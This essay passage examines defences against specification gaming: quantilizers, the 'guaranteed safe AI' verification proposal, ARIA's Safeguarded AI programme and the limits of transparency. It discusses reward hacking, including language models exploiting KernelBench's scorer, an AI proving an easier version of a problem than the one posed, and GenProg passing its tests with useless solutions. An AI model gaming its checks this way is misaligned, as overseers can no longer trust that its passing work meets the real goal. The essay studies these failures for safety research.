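Skalse and colleagues recommend restricting the policies available or limiting how hard the system optimizes. A quantilizer, for example, chooses at random from the better candidates instead of taking the best one. If a planner ranks a million routes, an error in the map may make one of them look shortest. A random choice from the best 1 per cent, which is 10,000 routes, would return that route once in 10,000 tries on average.

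Picking at random from the best-scoring menus works well against a rare error such as the vinegar entry, but it does little when the objective overvalues a whole class of solutions. If most of those menus consist largely of bouillon, bran or molasses, a random pick is still likely to give a bad dinner.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove that a system is safe before it acts. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

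The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier approves its output. In well-founded AI, people also understand the agent's components. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be much easier to build than a readable agent, since the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. People don't have to follow the proof, because they can rely on a proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

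The specification is harder to obtain, and the paper discusses several sources for it.

| Source of the specification | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | A DNA synthesiser provably cannot make certain pathogens | Gets much harder in open-ended settings |
| Learned from people | The system infers a reward function from human behaviour | The data fit several functions, and people can't easily read the result |
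| Deliberately cautious rules | The system must have no incentive to influence the outside world | The rules may forbid useful actions |
| Assistance game | The proof shows that the system benefits the person | Needs a correct account of how behaviour reflects preferences |
| Written by AI, audited by people | People check each part of a larger specification | People have to recognise the mistakes |

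Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for a concept such as harm may track it well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a system optimizes for the stand-in. Skalse, a lead author on their paper, also led the study of reward hacking, so the proposal was written with the problem in mind.

One proposed way to reduce optimization pressure is to use a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. This would help with objectives like Dantzig's, which always rewarded more dry weight. But GenProg's tests and the maze robot's formula could also be satisfied completely, and both had easy solutions that were useless.

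Those cases closely resemble what Dalrymple and colleagues propose. They write that automated planners can serve as "self-verifying AI systems" because their plans reach the goal and satisfy a formal specification by construction, and they list program synthesis among the methods they build on. The maze controller had the kind of guarantee they want, but it still blocked the other robot.

Some of the paper's examples are better protected against specification gaming than others. When AI translates a program between languages, the specification can require the new program to behave exactly like the old one. Returning an empty list would fail, since the requirement covers every input. The climate engineering example specifies a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. It is only a sketch, but taken literally it leaves out farming, cost and much else that people care about.

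Critics of formal verification for AI object that the real world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of *n* steps that is safe in the model should be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound weakens quickly as plans get longer. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety for a thousand-step plan is only about 37 per cent.

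Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could plan reliably, in which case accurate models must be possible. Even if such models are possible, people may not be able to read or verify them. The researchers doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, so they suggest specifying a range of possible human behaviour and proving safety for all of it, which makes the proof harder.

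Their last answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes them explicit. Similarly, they argue that most other approaches also need specifications in some form. Both points are good reasons to prefer written assumptions to hidden ones. But a reader still has to judge whether the assumptions are true, and the word "guaranteed" may make that easier to forget.

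### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that is one of the largest attempts to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original 2024 plan included a "gatekeeper" that would check powerful AI's output against mathematical guarantees before anyone used it.

In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why ARIA had cancelled a planned machine-learning project. General AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA decided to spend more on tools for mathematical modelling and proof. He added that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for an AI to "reward hack" than feedback from tests, because a proof covers all cases.

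He is right about the gap between tests and proofs. But a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement, as happened when the AI system Aristotle proved an easier version of an Erdős problem.

The revised plan of May 2026 treats this risk as central. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search grows, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and audit carefully. One part of the programme therefore develops ways to help people state their requirements and to show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Another part studies how groups with different preferences could agree on acceptable risks.

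ARIA's programme has become less ambitious about controlling frontier AI directly. Ammann considers early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and the initial focus is now cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions, while a separate team tries to break each system. This is a sensible start because many security properties can be stated precisely, and the team attacking the software may find assumptions that the proof left out. The work will provide less evidence about broad objectives such as avoiding harm. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

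### How far transparency goes

The claim that transparency is sufficient for safety is most defensible when the specification and solutions are short, people understand the subject, and they check each solution before acting on it. They can then find and repair loopholes one at a time without much trouble. Dantzig's diet nearly meets these conditions, and the worst result was a mouthful of brine. But in such cases, the safety comes largely from the checking and the small scale. The same readable components offer much weaker protection when a plan has a million steps or an action cannot be undone.

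A stronger position is that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. A proof is only as good as its specification, so somebody has to be able to read the specification and the model behind it. This is a convincing requirement for high assurance, although an opaque system could be safe without anybody being able to show it. The requirement also doesn't extend to every component. Dalrymple and colleagues' verifier could approve the output of a neural network, and the engineers who corrected KernelBench's scorer did not need to understand the language models that had exploited it.

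Others may conclude that transparency is useful mainly for diagnosis. The earlier cases support this most directly, because people usually explained a loophole from the specification only after a search had found it. The best evidence against it is the test for assumptions that a system can falsify, which works before any controller exists. This test needs a specification in a formal language, so in that setting readability also helps with prevention. Nobody has a comparable test for a goal that omits something important, such as the beaver.
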